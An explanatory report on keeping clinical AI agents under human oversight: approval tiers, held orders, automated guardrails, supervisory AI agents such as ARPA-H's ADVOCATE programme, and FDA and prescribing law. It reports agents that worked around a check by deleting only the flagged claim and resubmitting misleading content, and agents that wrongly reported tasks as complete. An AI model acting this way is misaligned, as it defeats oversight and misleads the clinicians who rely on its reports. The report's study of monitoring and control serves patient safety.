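An agent's degree of autonomy doesn't determine its risk either. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026) examined 557 "skills", which are packages that equip an agent for particular tasks. It rated 244 of them at a middle level of autonomy, where the agent completes a bounded digital task by itself. Of those, 87 had no clinical impact, while 110 could influence clinical decisions.

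### Recording what an agent may do

A doctor's or nurse's scope of practice defines the services they may provide. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a possible equivalent for licensed AI, which would specify the services it may provide, to which patients, and with how much autonomy. In the JMIR scale, an *automation scope of practice* records what an AI system may do and under what conditions. The potassium agent's scope might let it book a repeat test within a week if the potassium is below 6 and a recent kidney test is on file. It might also let the agent prepare dose changes but not release them.

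*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, which shares two authors with the scale, explains how a hospital could write such a document. The hospital divides the workflow into tasks and gives each a provisional tier based on its risk, its urgency, how easily someone can verify the output and how much the task relies on a doctor's judgement. It then checks whether the criteria call for closer review, and decides who may act, who must supervise and when to escalate. Tier 0 contains decisions that nobody may delegate to AI, such as chemotherapy dosing. Tier 1 covers drafting and summarising, tier 2 covers analysis that a physician must accept before acting on it, and tier 3 covers limited delegated actions such as booking follow-up under a protocol.

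A task would move to a stricter tier if the patient's condition were unstable, the data were incomplete, or the patient were unlike those used to validate the system.

An *autonomy safety case* sets out the hospital's reasons for letting the agent act on its own and the risks that remain. Its evidence comes from the actual deployment, so good results at another hospital would not be enough.

The recoverability paper describes a related safety case with four parts. The first covers which actions the agent may take and when they would be restricted or ended. The second requires a record of what the agent has done and who is responsible for any unfinished follow-up. The third identifies who supervises the agent and how they would take over. The fourth covers continuing evidence as the software and patients change. Developers would supply evidence about each version of the model, and the health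 system would own and maintain the case.

If a supporting condition fails, the hospital should withhold, downgrade or suspend the action. For example, if the potassium agent stops receiving the laboratory's comments on broken cells, it could return to displaying results instead of preparing dose changes. Liu and Liu stress that more autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level. They test the scale only on documented systems and hypothetical scenarios, which illustrates how to classify an agent but doesn't establish that A3 is safe. They call for independent studies of whether different people would assign the same level to an agent.

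### Who must approve a change of medicine?

Three professional proposals go further and specify which clinician should decide. They are the pharmacy proposal by Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues, *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* by Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), and *Generative AI Needs a Pilot* by Miura, Takahashi and Kubota (2026), which is about nursing in primary care.

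| Step | Pharmacy | Nephrology | Nursing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a dose | Pharmacist and prescriber | A clinician | An authorised prescriber |
| Starting an immunosuppressant | Pharmacist and prescriber | A clinician, with the AI only advising | An authorised prescriber |
| Ordering an additional test | Not covered | A clinician | A physician |
| Telling the patient about a new dose | Pharmacist | Not specified | A nurse, who escalates it to a physician |

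The pharmacy proposal is the strictest about medicines, requiring both a pharmacist and a prescriber to approve any new treatment, dose adjustment, choice of antimicrobial, substitution or planned withdrawal of a drug. At two minutes per reviewer, this would double the review time for the health system with 20,000 medicine changes a year, from 667 hours to 1,333. Pharmacists and doctors probably look for different problems, so a second check may add more here than it did for pairs of nurses, provided the pharmacist doesn't simply rely on the doctor's approval. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues recognise the burden and ask hospitals to assess staffing before introducing such a system.

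Thongprayoon and colleagues let an agent monitor laboratory values, find missing tests and draft documents by itself. A clinician must confirm medication adjustments based on guidelines, and clinicians alone make decisions such as changing a dialysis prescription. Halving a spironolactone dose because of high potassium would most naturally fall in the group that needs confirmation. They would let these limits vary by setting, with stricter approval requirements in intensive care than in routine monitoring of chronic disease.

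Miura and colleagues want advanced practice nurses, such as nurse practitioners, to review messages, draft notes and low-risk triage before physicians see them. In the potassium case, a nurse would correct the draft message but pass it to a physician because it announces a change of treatment. Nurse review could spare physicians a lot of routine reading, though Miura and colleagues acknowledge that without protected time it would just move the work to nurses.

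All three proposals give an important role to their authors' own field, but they agree that an agent should not change a dose without a clinician's decision. A clinic could adopt that rule before settling whether a pharmacist must also sign.

### Eight actions compared

The table applies four of the criteria to common actions. It leaves out uncertainty because that depends on the case, but uncertainty should lead to escalation for any action listed. The last column is a judgement and does not come from any trial.

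| Action | Possible harm | Can people undo it in time? | When would they notice an error? | What depends on it? | Should it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a record | None directly | Yes | Often only by checking the source | Every later step | No |
| Drafting a note | Little | Yes | When the clinician edits it | Little until someone files it | No |
| Filing a note | Can be severe, as with a false allergy | Only before others act on it | Perhaps months later | Later clinicians and agents | Yes |
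| Renewing a stable medicine | Usually small, occasionally severe | Often, within days | At the next test or visit | Weeks of treatment | Yes, unless any required tests are current |
| Changing a dose | Can be severe | Sometimes, within hours or days | At the next test or when symptoms appear | The message and the repeat test | Yes |
| Ordering a test | Small for a routine repeat, severe if an urgent test is late | Yes, before the deadline | When the result is late or unhelpful | The next treatment decision | No if a protocol fixes the test and date, otherwise yes |
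| Messaging a result | Can be severe if the patient acts on it | Often not | If the patient questions it | What the patient does next | Yes for abnormal results or changed treatment |
| Closing a follow-up task | Severe if work remains | Only if someone notices | Perhaps never | Whether anyone looks again | Yes, unless software confirms that the work is complete |

Filing a note is more serious than it looks, because later clinicians and agents may act on its errors. One person interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues warned that putting AI-written histories straight into permanent records would eventually cause "terrible mistakes" that severely affected patients' lives. Miura and colleagues would keep an AI draft out of the legal record until a person signs it.

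Prescription renewals are the hardest to decide. A clinic could reasonably let an agent renew an allergy tablet and have a person review the renewal the next day. A renewal of spironolactone, which is on Utah's list, should wait for a person unless recent potassium and kidney tests are acceptable.

Actions that wait for a person don't always need separate approvals. In the potassium case, a clinician could approve the dose, the message and the repeat test together, but closing the task should come later. For the warfarin patient, Liu and Liu would keep the follow-up open until the right patient's result had arrived, someone had documented a review and someone was responsible for any further work. Under that rule, the potassium agent couldn't close the task on the day it booked the repeat test.

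### Scheduling a scan for a swollen leg

Sean Kelly, chief medical officer of the health technology company Imprivata, argues in an article for Medical Device Network that even booking an appointment is a poor candidate for full automation. He imagines a patient referred for an ultrasound because of new swelling in a leg. An agent books the scan for the following week, and the task shows as complete. But the swelling comes from a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot, which travels to the patient's lungs before the scan and puts them in intensive care.

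The case is hypothetical, and Kelly's employer may benefit from demand for the access controls he recommends for agents. But the danger is realistic, because doctors normally want a suspected clot scanned within about a day. An agent that books a slot next week has in effect decided that the scan isn't urgent. The booking is easy to change, but it looks like any other appointment, so nobody has a reason to change it.

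Madrid-García, Benavent and Merino-Barbancho (2025), in *From chat to act*, use a similar step to illustrate what agents could do without human intervention. Their agent receives a patient with suspected giant-cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness, and reserves an ultrasound slot. The patient may well be safer if the agent books the first available slot within minutes than if the referral waits for a clerk, but could lose their sight if the agent treats the request as routine.

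Reviewing every booking would waste a lot of time. It would be better to require the referring clinician to state the latest acceptable date, then let the agent book any slot up to that date. The agent would pass the case to a person if the referral had no date, if no slot was free in time, or if the patient reported a new symptom such as breathlessness. The clinician has usually just seen the patient, so choosing the date should take seconds.

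This arrangement would not catch a clinician's own mistakes about urgency. It also relies on the agent to recognise a dangerous new symptom, and even the best models were weakest at triage in Amazon's test with simulated patients. Any report of a new symptom should therefore go to a person, even if the agent classifies it as minor.

### Where the proposals disagree

The proposals differ most on triage, orders and prescribing. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* would let an agent support low-risk triage under a protocol, with humans monitoring the results afterwards. *From Algorithm to Bedside* sorts uses of AI by traffic-light colours. It puts unsupervised patient triage in the red zone, which covers uses to avoid unless there is formal evidence and governance. The simulated-patient results support the stricter position for now.

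Miura and colleagues would prohibit AI from placing any order, while the tiered scheme allows an agent to start predefined steps in routine monitoring. A total ban seems too strict for a repeat blood test, because a rule can specify the test and its date. For the swollen leg, a ban would be safer than a loosely written protocol.

Some policy organisations accept much more autonomy. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) discusses hypertension care that could eventually include fully autonomous systems working under defined protocols, though it notes that most products on the market are still assistive or semi-autonomous. Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act*, a proposed model law, has a category for AI authorised to diagnose, treat or prescribe independently. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues, by contrast, would rule out fully autonomous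 high-risk prescribing.

*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes delegating by case instead of by action. The AI would act alone for patients who meet set criteria and support a clinician with the rest. This could save more time than making every dose change wait for a person, since many changes are straightforward. But it is safe only if the criteria reliably identify the straightforward cases, and a potassium patient may look straightforward when important history is missing from the record.

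No study has tested how any of these schemes affects patients. The professional proposals are editorials, commentaries or conceptual reviews, and the tiers and the recoverability framework are also conceptual. The nursing scoping review found no study that had evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error.

Under Liu and Liu's recoverability framework, a shrinking recovery margin should predict missed escalations and difficult takeovers better than the severity of the patient's illness and the agent's task performance do. Using that margin to restrict an agent should also reduce those failures compared with existing safeguards, without too many unnecessary escalations or too much extra work. Liu and Liu say that if well-powered studies found neither effect, the framework or the way hospitals apply it would need rethinking.

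## How can a review point be built so that the review is real?

A review point has to stop an agent from acting alone, for example by changing a dose, and get a busy reviewer to notice any errors. The first is a fairly ordinary software problem, but the second is much harder. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the example of a clinician who approves an agent's order in under five seconds. This satisfies a rule requiring a human in the loop, even though the clinician has hardly looked at the order.

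### Holding the order

The clinic starts by limiting the potassium agent's permissions. The agent's account can read the patient's results, medicines and notes and create a held order, but it can't release one. SMART on FHIR, a standard for granting software access to health records, lets a hospital restrict an agent to certain types of data, certain patients and a limited session. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that many products request broad access at installation because that makes them easier to connect, and it advises hospitals to negotiate the access down to the minimum.

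The record system has to reject any order from the agent's account that isn't a draft. Restricting the agent by type of data is not enough, because a draft order and an active one differ mainly in their status code. The agent also needs its own account, because under the clinician's login its signature would be indistinguishable from the clinician's.

The record system has to enforce the wait for approval. An instruction such as "always get approval before changing a dose" may work most of the time, but an agent can misread it or lose track of it during a long task. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes an architecture in which the surrounding software pauses the work at set checkpoints, without relying on any agent to stop itself.

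Ngo and colleagues sketch how this could work in pathology. The software stores each case's current state and the permitted moves to the next one. When their example agent proposes a panel of tissue stains, the case can move to the ordering step only if the pathologist approves or modifies the panel. For the potassium agent, the states could be "proposed", "approved", "released" and "confirmed", and only a clinician's account could move an order from "proposed" to "approved".

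Another sketch by Ngo and colleagues shows how easily a design can omit the wait for approval. According to a table in the article, the agent orders a required tumour test only after a human approves it. But the list of permitted moves goes from "not reported" to placing the order, with no approval state in between. Ngo and colleagues present their sketches as simplified teaching examples, but software built from that list would order the test without approval. A clinic should therefore test the software itself, for example by trying to release an order from the agent's account in a copy of the record system.

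Messaging the patient and closing the task need the same protection. Otherwise the agent could tell the patient to halve the tablets while the order is still waiting for approval. Each approval should apply only to the version the clinician saw. If the agent edits the draft, or a new potassium result arrives before release, the order should return to "proposed".

### What the reviewer sees and what happens next

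The approval screen for one invented patient might contain the following.

| Part of the screen | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Result | Potassium 5.8 mmol/L this morning and 4.9 in March, with the laboratory's comment that some blood cells had broken |
| Related data | Last kidney test, marked as 14 months old, and current medicines with the date of the last pharmacy fill |
| Proposed change | Spironolactone from 25 mg to 12.5 mg a day, with the draft message |
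| Unresolved doubts | The result may be false, there is no recent kidney test, and nobody has confirmed which dose the patient takes |
| Choices | Approve, change, reject, or repeat the test first |

A clinician who sees this screen would probably repeat the test urgently before changing the dose. The summary "Potassium 5.8, halve spironolactone" would give the clinician no reason to repeat the test.

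*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends showing the agent's reasoning as well as the proposed action. But in Ghafouri's experiment, the agent's reasoning made AI reviewers worse at noticing values it had misreported, so it seems safer to show the original data first and let the clinician open the reasoning if needed. How much to show is still an open question. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) call for studies of how an AI should hand a case to a doctor, because the doctor can miss a problem when given too little information or too much.

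The screen can also show a more useful question than "Approve?". Ngo and colleagues give each human checkpoint a specific task. Before a test that depends on a diagnosis, the pathologist confirms that the agent read the diagnosis correctly. Before a message about a serious finding, the pathologist approves the recipient and the text. On the potassium screen, the questions could be whether the sample is reliable and whether the kidney test is recent enough.

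The system then logs the clinician's decision, the version of the draft and the time. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends that logs for agents be as detailed as those for people, including which data the agent read for which patient and what action resulted. If the log also records whether the clinician opened the laboratory's comment, the clinic can find five-second approvals, though opening the comment doesn't prove that the clinician read it.

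After release, the agent reads the order back from the record to confirm that the new dose is active for the right patient. It also checks that the laboratory has received the repeat test and that the message has gone out. If a confirmation is missing, the agent must look for the order before sending it again. If the clinic has separate software for these checks, that is a better choice than the agent, given how agents coped with faulty tools in the earlier tests.

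The clinic also needs a plan for orders that nobody signs. An order for a patient with a potassium of 5.8 might have a deadline of a few hours, after which the case passes to the clinician on call. The system should never release the order automatically at the deadline, because then a clinician who was too busy to review it would count as having approved it.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends a tested way to pause the whole agent, with rules on what triggers a pause, who can order one and how the work continues meanwhile. The clinic might pause the potassium agent if the share of results leading to a dose change suddenly doubled. Rehearsing the pause would show whether enough staff are available at night to take over the work.

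### Automatic checks before the action

Software can remove some errors before a clinician sees the order, and *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) measured how many. The Berlin team wrote 48 fictional cases in which an agent had to record whether a finding had reached the right doctor, prepare notes for a meeting about cancer treatment, or update a recommended follow-up. For 43 of them, the team wrote a second version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. In one, a transfer letter named the wrong side for a collapsed lung. These statements contained no hidden instructions, so the experiment did not test resistance to deliberate attacks.

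Six agents completed all 91 versions under three levels of protection, or 1,638 runs in total. The first level had only basic checks, such as permissions and whether the patient matched. The second added 11 fixed rules, for example that a cited report must be current and belong to the right examination. The third added a language model that compared each proposed action with the sources. When a check blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could revise the action up to twice.

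| Protection | Runs with a high-severity error | Share of blocks that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Basic checks | 19.4% | No blocks |
| Basic checks and fixed rules | 16.7% | 64% |
| Basic checks, fixed rules and a language model | 13.2% | 68% |

High-severity errors were those that could have an immediate consequence for the patient, such as recording the wrong side. The rules and the language model together prevented about a third of these errors, a reduction of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5). The effect of the rules alone could be due to chance. The choice of agent mattered more than either safeguard, since error rates with basic checks ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. A Claude model helped draft the cases, which may have given Sonnet an advantage.

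The unnecessary blocks did little damage in the experiment because the agents revised their work and still completed about as many tasks correctly. But they would be a serious problem if each one went to a clinician. With both safeguards, the software blocked 595 actions in 546 runs. At that rate, clinicians would review about 1,090 blocks per 1,000 cases, more than if they checked every case once, and 740 of those blocks would be unnecessary.

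It therefore makes sense to return a blocked action to the agent first, but the agent's revision can't be trusted automatically either. In 41 of the 170 runs with at least one justified block, a high-severity error remained. Some agents removed only the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content. The potassium screen should show the clinician what the software blocked and what the agent changed afterwards.

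### Where to aim human review

Even with both safeguards, 17.4% of the versions with misleading information ended in a high-severity error. The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of runs, equally often whether or not an error followed, and 58% of the wrong statements they wrote cited it as their source. A rule can confirm that a transfer letter exists and belongs to the patient, but it can't detect that the letter names the wrong side. Using a larger language model as the checker for two of the agents did not reduce errors further.

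This probably explains why the results were so much worse than in Ghafouri's experiment, where rules and AI reviewers together found 97% of planted errors. Most of the planted errors in that experiment conflicted with the record or skipped a required step, but in the radiology cases the record itself contained the false statement.

Eminovic and colleagues conclude that human review should target statements that automatic safeguards can't verify. They suggest flagging statements that conflict with another source, making agents express uncertainty when sources disagree, and having a person confirm before a task closes. The last suggestion follows from the finding that 55% of high-severity errors occurred when the agent reported the task as complete.

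In the potassium case, software would check the age of the kidney test. The clinician would spend the time saved on the conflict between a hospital letter, which says the patient had stopped spironolactone, and the pharmacy record, which shows a new supply last week. The letter might mislead the clinician too, but the clinician can phone the patient and ask. No clinicians took part in the experiment, so it shows where errors remain after automatic checks, but not how many a reviewer would catch. All the cases were synthetic and text-only.

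### A diagnostic agent that withholds its advice

Advice in a chat reaches the patient immediately, so it can't wait for review the way a draft order in the record can. Google researchers tried to address this with a guardrailed version of AMIE, the diagnostic agent whose reviewers sometimes made its diagnoses worse. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, AMIE interviewed patients by text while a second AI component checked every reply for individual medical advice and rewrote it if necessary. The researchers added this component because they thought instructions alone were not a sufficient safeguard.

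After the interview, AMIE wrote a note and a draft message containing the diagnosis and next steps. The reviewing physician saw both beside the full transcript and could edit them. The physician then either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

Patient actors performed 60 cases with AMIE and with two comparison groups. One group had 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other had 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Like AMIE, both groups had to withhold advice and write up the case for review. More experienced physicians reviewed all the cases without knowing who had conducted each interview.

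| Measure | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct, as graded by AI | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated poor or worse | 20% | 35% | 25% |

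AMIE did well, but the comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, as the researchers acknowledge. Doctors are used to discussing a diagnosis while they ask questions, and none of those in the study had been trained to interview patients without doing so. The result is stronger evidence that an agent can interview patients while withholding its conclusions than that it outperforms clinicians in general. The withholding was also imperfect, since raters found possible individual advice in one interview in ten, though no definite advice in any.

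Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than conducting a full text consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier study, so differences between the studies may explain part of the reduction. With the same percentage reduction, a potassium case that takes six minutes by hand would take 3.6 minutes to review. The health system with 100,000 results a year would then need 6,000 hours for review, compared with the 3,333 hours estimated for two-minute reviews. AMIE's long notes also took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' notes, and physicians said in interviews that the work took considerable effort.

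The reviewers had the original transcript, full editing rights and instructions to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Independent physicians still judged that in 43.3% of cases the reviewer had not edited the patient message appropriately. Lack of training may be one reason. Another is the limited set of choices, since reviewers said they wanted more flexible ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly. The potassium screen offers "repeat the test first" because a clinician who can only approve or reject may approve a doubtful order to avoid leaving the patient without treatment.

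AMIE has since interviewed real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults used it up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient was at risk or distressed, but never needed to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases.

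However, this version told patients about possible diagnoses before their own clinician had seen them, so the study did not test the guardrailed design. Watching each chat also uses the physician time that delayed review is meant to save. There were no stops in 100 chats, but the true stop rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The supervising physicians also talked to each patient afterwards and corrected any mistakes, so a chat without a stop could still have contained an error.

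### Protecting the reviewer's attention

To review well, a clinician needs time, authority, knowledge of the system and the ability to intervene, but a clinician who has all four can still stop paying attention. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends setting an expected review time and tracking how often reviewers override the agent.

The override rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate. In the earlier arithmetic, about 11% of the potassium agent's runs contained an error, so a clinician who changes only 1% of its proposals can catch at most one faulty run in eleven. The clinic needs an independent estimate of the agent's error rate to calculate this limit, for example from a careful audit of a random sample.

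Four other measures could help, with different levels of support.

| Measure | Use in the potassium clinic | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judgment first | The clinician chooses a dose before seeing the agent's | Direct evidence, but mixed |
| Planted test cases | The system mixes fictitious wrong orders with real ones | Good for measuring catch rates, uncertain as a way to improve them |
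| Cap on volume | One clinician reviews at most 20 orders in a session | Indirect evidence |
| Short delay | An approved message waits ten minutes before it goes out | Mainly a practical argument |

Independent checking helped pairs of nurses catch more errors, but doctors in the dermatology experiment often stuck to a wrong first answer. A clinic could have reviewers judge one order in ten independently of the agent and send disagreements to a second clinician. The clinic would learn how often reviewers and the agent differ without doubling everyone's work.

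Planted cases would let the clinic count the known errors a reviewer missed, which it can't do from ordinary approvals. A precise estimate of the catch rate would take time. If a clinician catches 20 of 30 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is 47% to 83%. If the clinician reviews 20 orders a day and one in fifty is planted, collecting those 30 cases would take 75 working days. Pooling several clinicians' results would be faster but would hide differences between them.

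It is less clear whether planted cases make reviewers more careful. In the experiment with drafted replies, errors appeared far more often than any clinic would plant them, and doctors still missed most of them. But those doctors got no feedback during the task, and clinicians who learn immediately what they missed might improve. The record system must also prevent planted orders from reaching a pharmacy or a patient.

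A cap of 20 orders makes sense because they take 40 to 80 minutes at two to four minutes each, and few people stay careful for much longer at repetitive work. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Hurried pathologists gave in to wrong advice no more often than others, but they made larger errors. A cap also requires a second reviewer for the remaining orders, because making the twenty-first patient wait until the next day creates a different risk.

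A short delay after approval gives the clinician time to cancel a message. This could have helped in the London practice where a distracted staff member saved the uncorrected summary. But a delay can't replace the decision itself, because if messages go out after ten minutes unless someone objects, most will go out without anyone looking at them.

### Software that supervises software

The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding an attempt to make advance approval by clinicians largely unnecessary. Its *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) calls for an agent that manages heart patients at home and can change existing prescriptions. A separate supervisory agent would assess the risk, accuracy and uncertainty of each output, then let it proceed or send it to a clinician. If the heart agent's reasoning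 deteriorated, the supervisor would stop it and switch it to a safe mode.

The document's stated goal is to move past the current practice of having clinicians approve AI outputs before they affect care. But it also requires participating health systems to get a clinician's approval in high-risk scenarios, so the programme would narrow human review without ending it.

The agency chose its teams in September 2026, according to *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care* (Hughes, 2026). ARPA-H says three companies will build heart agents and Stanford University will build the supervisor. Stanford's design filters out unusual outputs, applies rules, and then uses a research agent to audit individual claims and give reasons for each judgment. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently.

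Two of the companies also separate conversation from clinical decisions. In Updoc's system, rules written by clinicians check every proposed action against approved protocols before it takes effect. Atman Health (2026) uses a language model to talk to patients and read records, but a rules engine with more than 9,000 clinical criteria makes the decisions. The company's chief medical officer, Rahul Deo, warns that a single wrong adjustment can put a heart failure patient in the emergency department with high potassium. A rules engine gives the same answer to the same inputs, and a reviewer can inspect how it got there. But the engine still relies on the language model's reading of the record, so a misleading letter could cause it to produce the same wrong dose every time.

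At the programme's launch, ARPA-H said the supervisory agent would ensure that clinical agents give safe and effective recommendations, but the programme's numerical targets are more modest. Before the patient trials, the heart agent's serious error rate should be below 3%, and the supervisor should score above 95% on judging the agent's accuracy. If the agent took 10,000 actions with 300 serious errors, and the supervisor judged 95% of both the right and the wrong actions correctly, the supervisor would miss 15 errors. It would send 770 actions to clinicians, including the other 285 errors.

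A clinician who reviewed all 10,000 actions and caught a third of the errors would miss 200. Software that met the target could find far more errors and leave clinicians with less than a tenth of the reviews, but they would still have to decide the 770 flagged cases. If they again caught only a third of the errors, they would approve 190 of the 285 in those cases. With the 15 that the software missed, 205 errors would take effect. Clinicians should do better than that, because more than a third of the cases they see would contain an error and the software would give its reason for flagging each one. Even so, most of the benefit depends on good human review.

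The supervisor could also miss far more than 5% of errors if it fails on the same cases as the agent. ARPA-H lets one team apply to build both systems but wants them developed and trained independently, partly so that the supervisor doesn't learn to agree with the agent. That reduces the risk of shared mistakes, but both systems still rely on the same record. If the patient stopped taking spironolactone last week and told only her daughter, neither system will have that information. A clinician might not have it either, but could call and find out. The clinician can also ask whether the patient would accept a higher risk of heart failure symptoms to avoid high potassium, a choice that more accurate software can't make for her.

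A supervisory agent also can't replace checks on the cases it lets through. Goodman and Morgan compare a doctor who relies on an AI to escalate cases to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student appears at the office. A supervisory agent would escalate more of the right cases, but the doctor still wouldn't see the others. Clinicians would have to review a random sample of the approved actions to estimate what the agent misses.

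The programme's final phase will randomly assign patients to the new system or to usual care, and would end around December 2029 if it keeps to its 39-month schedule. If patients on the new system do better, that will be strong evidence for the system as a whole, but it won't show whether the supervisor can safely replace a clinician's approval of each dose change. Testing that would require a third group of patients whose dose changes a clinician approves first.

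## What do laws and regulators require, and what could they add?

As of December 2026, no general law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a clinician to approve each consequential action an AI agent takes. A hospital that let the potassium agent change doses alone would still face rules written for other purposes, mostly about medical devices and who may sign a prescription. A few narrower laws do require a person to decide every case, and experience with them is a guide to what a broader rule could achieve.

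### What the FDA exempts

In the United States, software meant to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which the FDA regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software for clinicians if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets that exemption, but the guidance is not binding.

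1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory analyser or a monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as a test result in the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

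In the guidance's example, software that turns an analyser's raw signal into a potassium level is a device, whereas a potassium result already in the record counts as medical information. The potassium agent therefore probably meets the first two criteria. Whether it meets the others depends on what it does with the result.

| What the potassium agent does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
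| Lists options for the clinician, with the data and guideline behind them | Exempt | The clinician chooses and can check the basis |
| Recommends one specific change to the clinician | A device, though the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate | A single treatment directive fails the third criterion |
| Changes the dose itself | A device | Nobody receives a recommendation or reviews its basis first |
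| Advises the patient to take a lower dose | A device | The recommendation goes to a patient, not a health professional |

The last row follows directly from the guidance. The third is an inference, because the guidance never mentions AI agents. But it is hard to see how software could support a clinician's judgment about a decision the clinician hasn't seen. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), Hashem Zikry, the emergency physician who argued for wider access to AI care, also interprets the exemption as covering AI only with a doctor in the loop.

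It is less clear whether the FDA's promise not to enforce covers a held order, even though a clinician has to sign it. An order to halve the spironolactone proposes one specific change, but for a patient whose blood sample may be unreliable, repeating the test first would also be reasonable. Because the order presents only one of the reasonable options, the promise might not apply.

The agency also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. It reasons that people rely on automation more when they have no time to consider anything else, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion. An agent that follows up mildly raised results in outpatients might meet it, while one that handles a potassium of 7 in an emergency department would not.

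The exemption depends on what the software is meant to let a clinician review, not on whether the clinician reviews it. A product that displays the guideline, the patient's data and a warning that the kidney test is 14 months old can remain exempt even if the doctor signs without reading any of it. The guidance therefore encourages good approval screens but creates no duty to use them. Device status does not ban software from acting alone, since a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a device that does.

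Booking the repeat test may fall outside device law, because the Cures Act also excludes administrative software such as appointment scheduling. That exclusion makes sense when a protocol sets the date, but less so for the patient with the swollen leg, where choosing a slot next week amounted to a clinical decision.

### What the FDA may do next

On 18 August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI, the technology behind language models. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper proposes judging risk by what the software does, from providing information to acting entirely on its own, and by how much harm would follow if someone relied on an incorrect output. The potassium agent would score fairly high on both measures when it changed a dose, and much lower when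 it booked a routine test.

The paper also considers a way of testing software that draws on how human clinicians are "evaluated and credentialed", as the FDA puts it in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. A device would first be tested on its knowledge, communication and safety. The maker would then have to confirm that it works in clinical conditions, using anything from old patient records to a randomised trial. One option in between is shadow deployment, in which the software runs alongside normal care without affecting it. Shadow deployment could finally measure how often the potassium agent proposes a wrong dose in a live record, but not how many of those errors a clinician would catch when approving orders.

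These are early ideas. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the paper asks 26 questions, some about agents, without addressing whether the FDA has the legal authority for everything it describes. The controls on products already in use, which matter most for software that changes after approval, may need new powers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports considering both independence and consequences, but wants the FDA to leave out tools that don't meet the legal definition of a device. Draft guidance could follow within a year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

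### May an AI prescribe?

The most prominent legal criticism of Utah's pilot comes from the law professors Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen and the physician Ravi Parikh, who raised two questions about federal law in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026. They wrote that Doctronic's system "should probably be considered a device", according to extracts in gutsandgrowth's medical blog post *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*. If it is a device, the company would typically need the FDA's authorisation before patients used it, even in a pilot, as Gerke explains in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*.

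They also ask who may prescribe. Under federal law, a pharmacy that dispenses a prescription drug without a prescription from "a practitioner licensed by law" commits misbranding, which can bring civil or criminal penalties. Gerke reads "practitioner" as a licensed human. Utah can choose not to enforce its own rules, but she told the Illinois News Bureau that a state waiver does not make an unproven technology lawful under federal law. Holland & Knight also lists the federal prescription requirement among the limits Utah cannot change.

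According to Penn LDI, Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. This argument has some force, because the federal text refers to a practitioner "licensed by law" and states grant those licences. But Utah has agreed not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic, which is different from licensing its software. Public Citizen, a consumer group, says it is unclear whether a practitioner can be nonhuman and suggests that Congress or the courts may have to decide. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe under certain conditions. Its sponsors presumably thought current law does not clearly allow this.

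Both objections become stronger as Utah withdraws review. In phase 1, a human practitioner is behind each prescription, and Doctronic could also argue that the AI only makes a recommendation that the physician can check. Neither answer works in phase 2, when physicians review renewals only afterwards.

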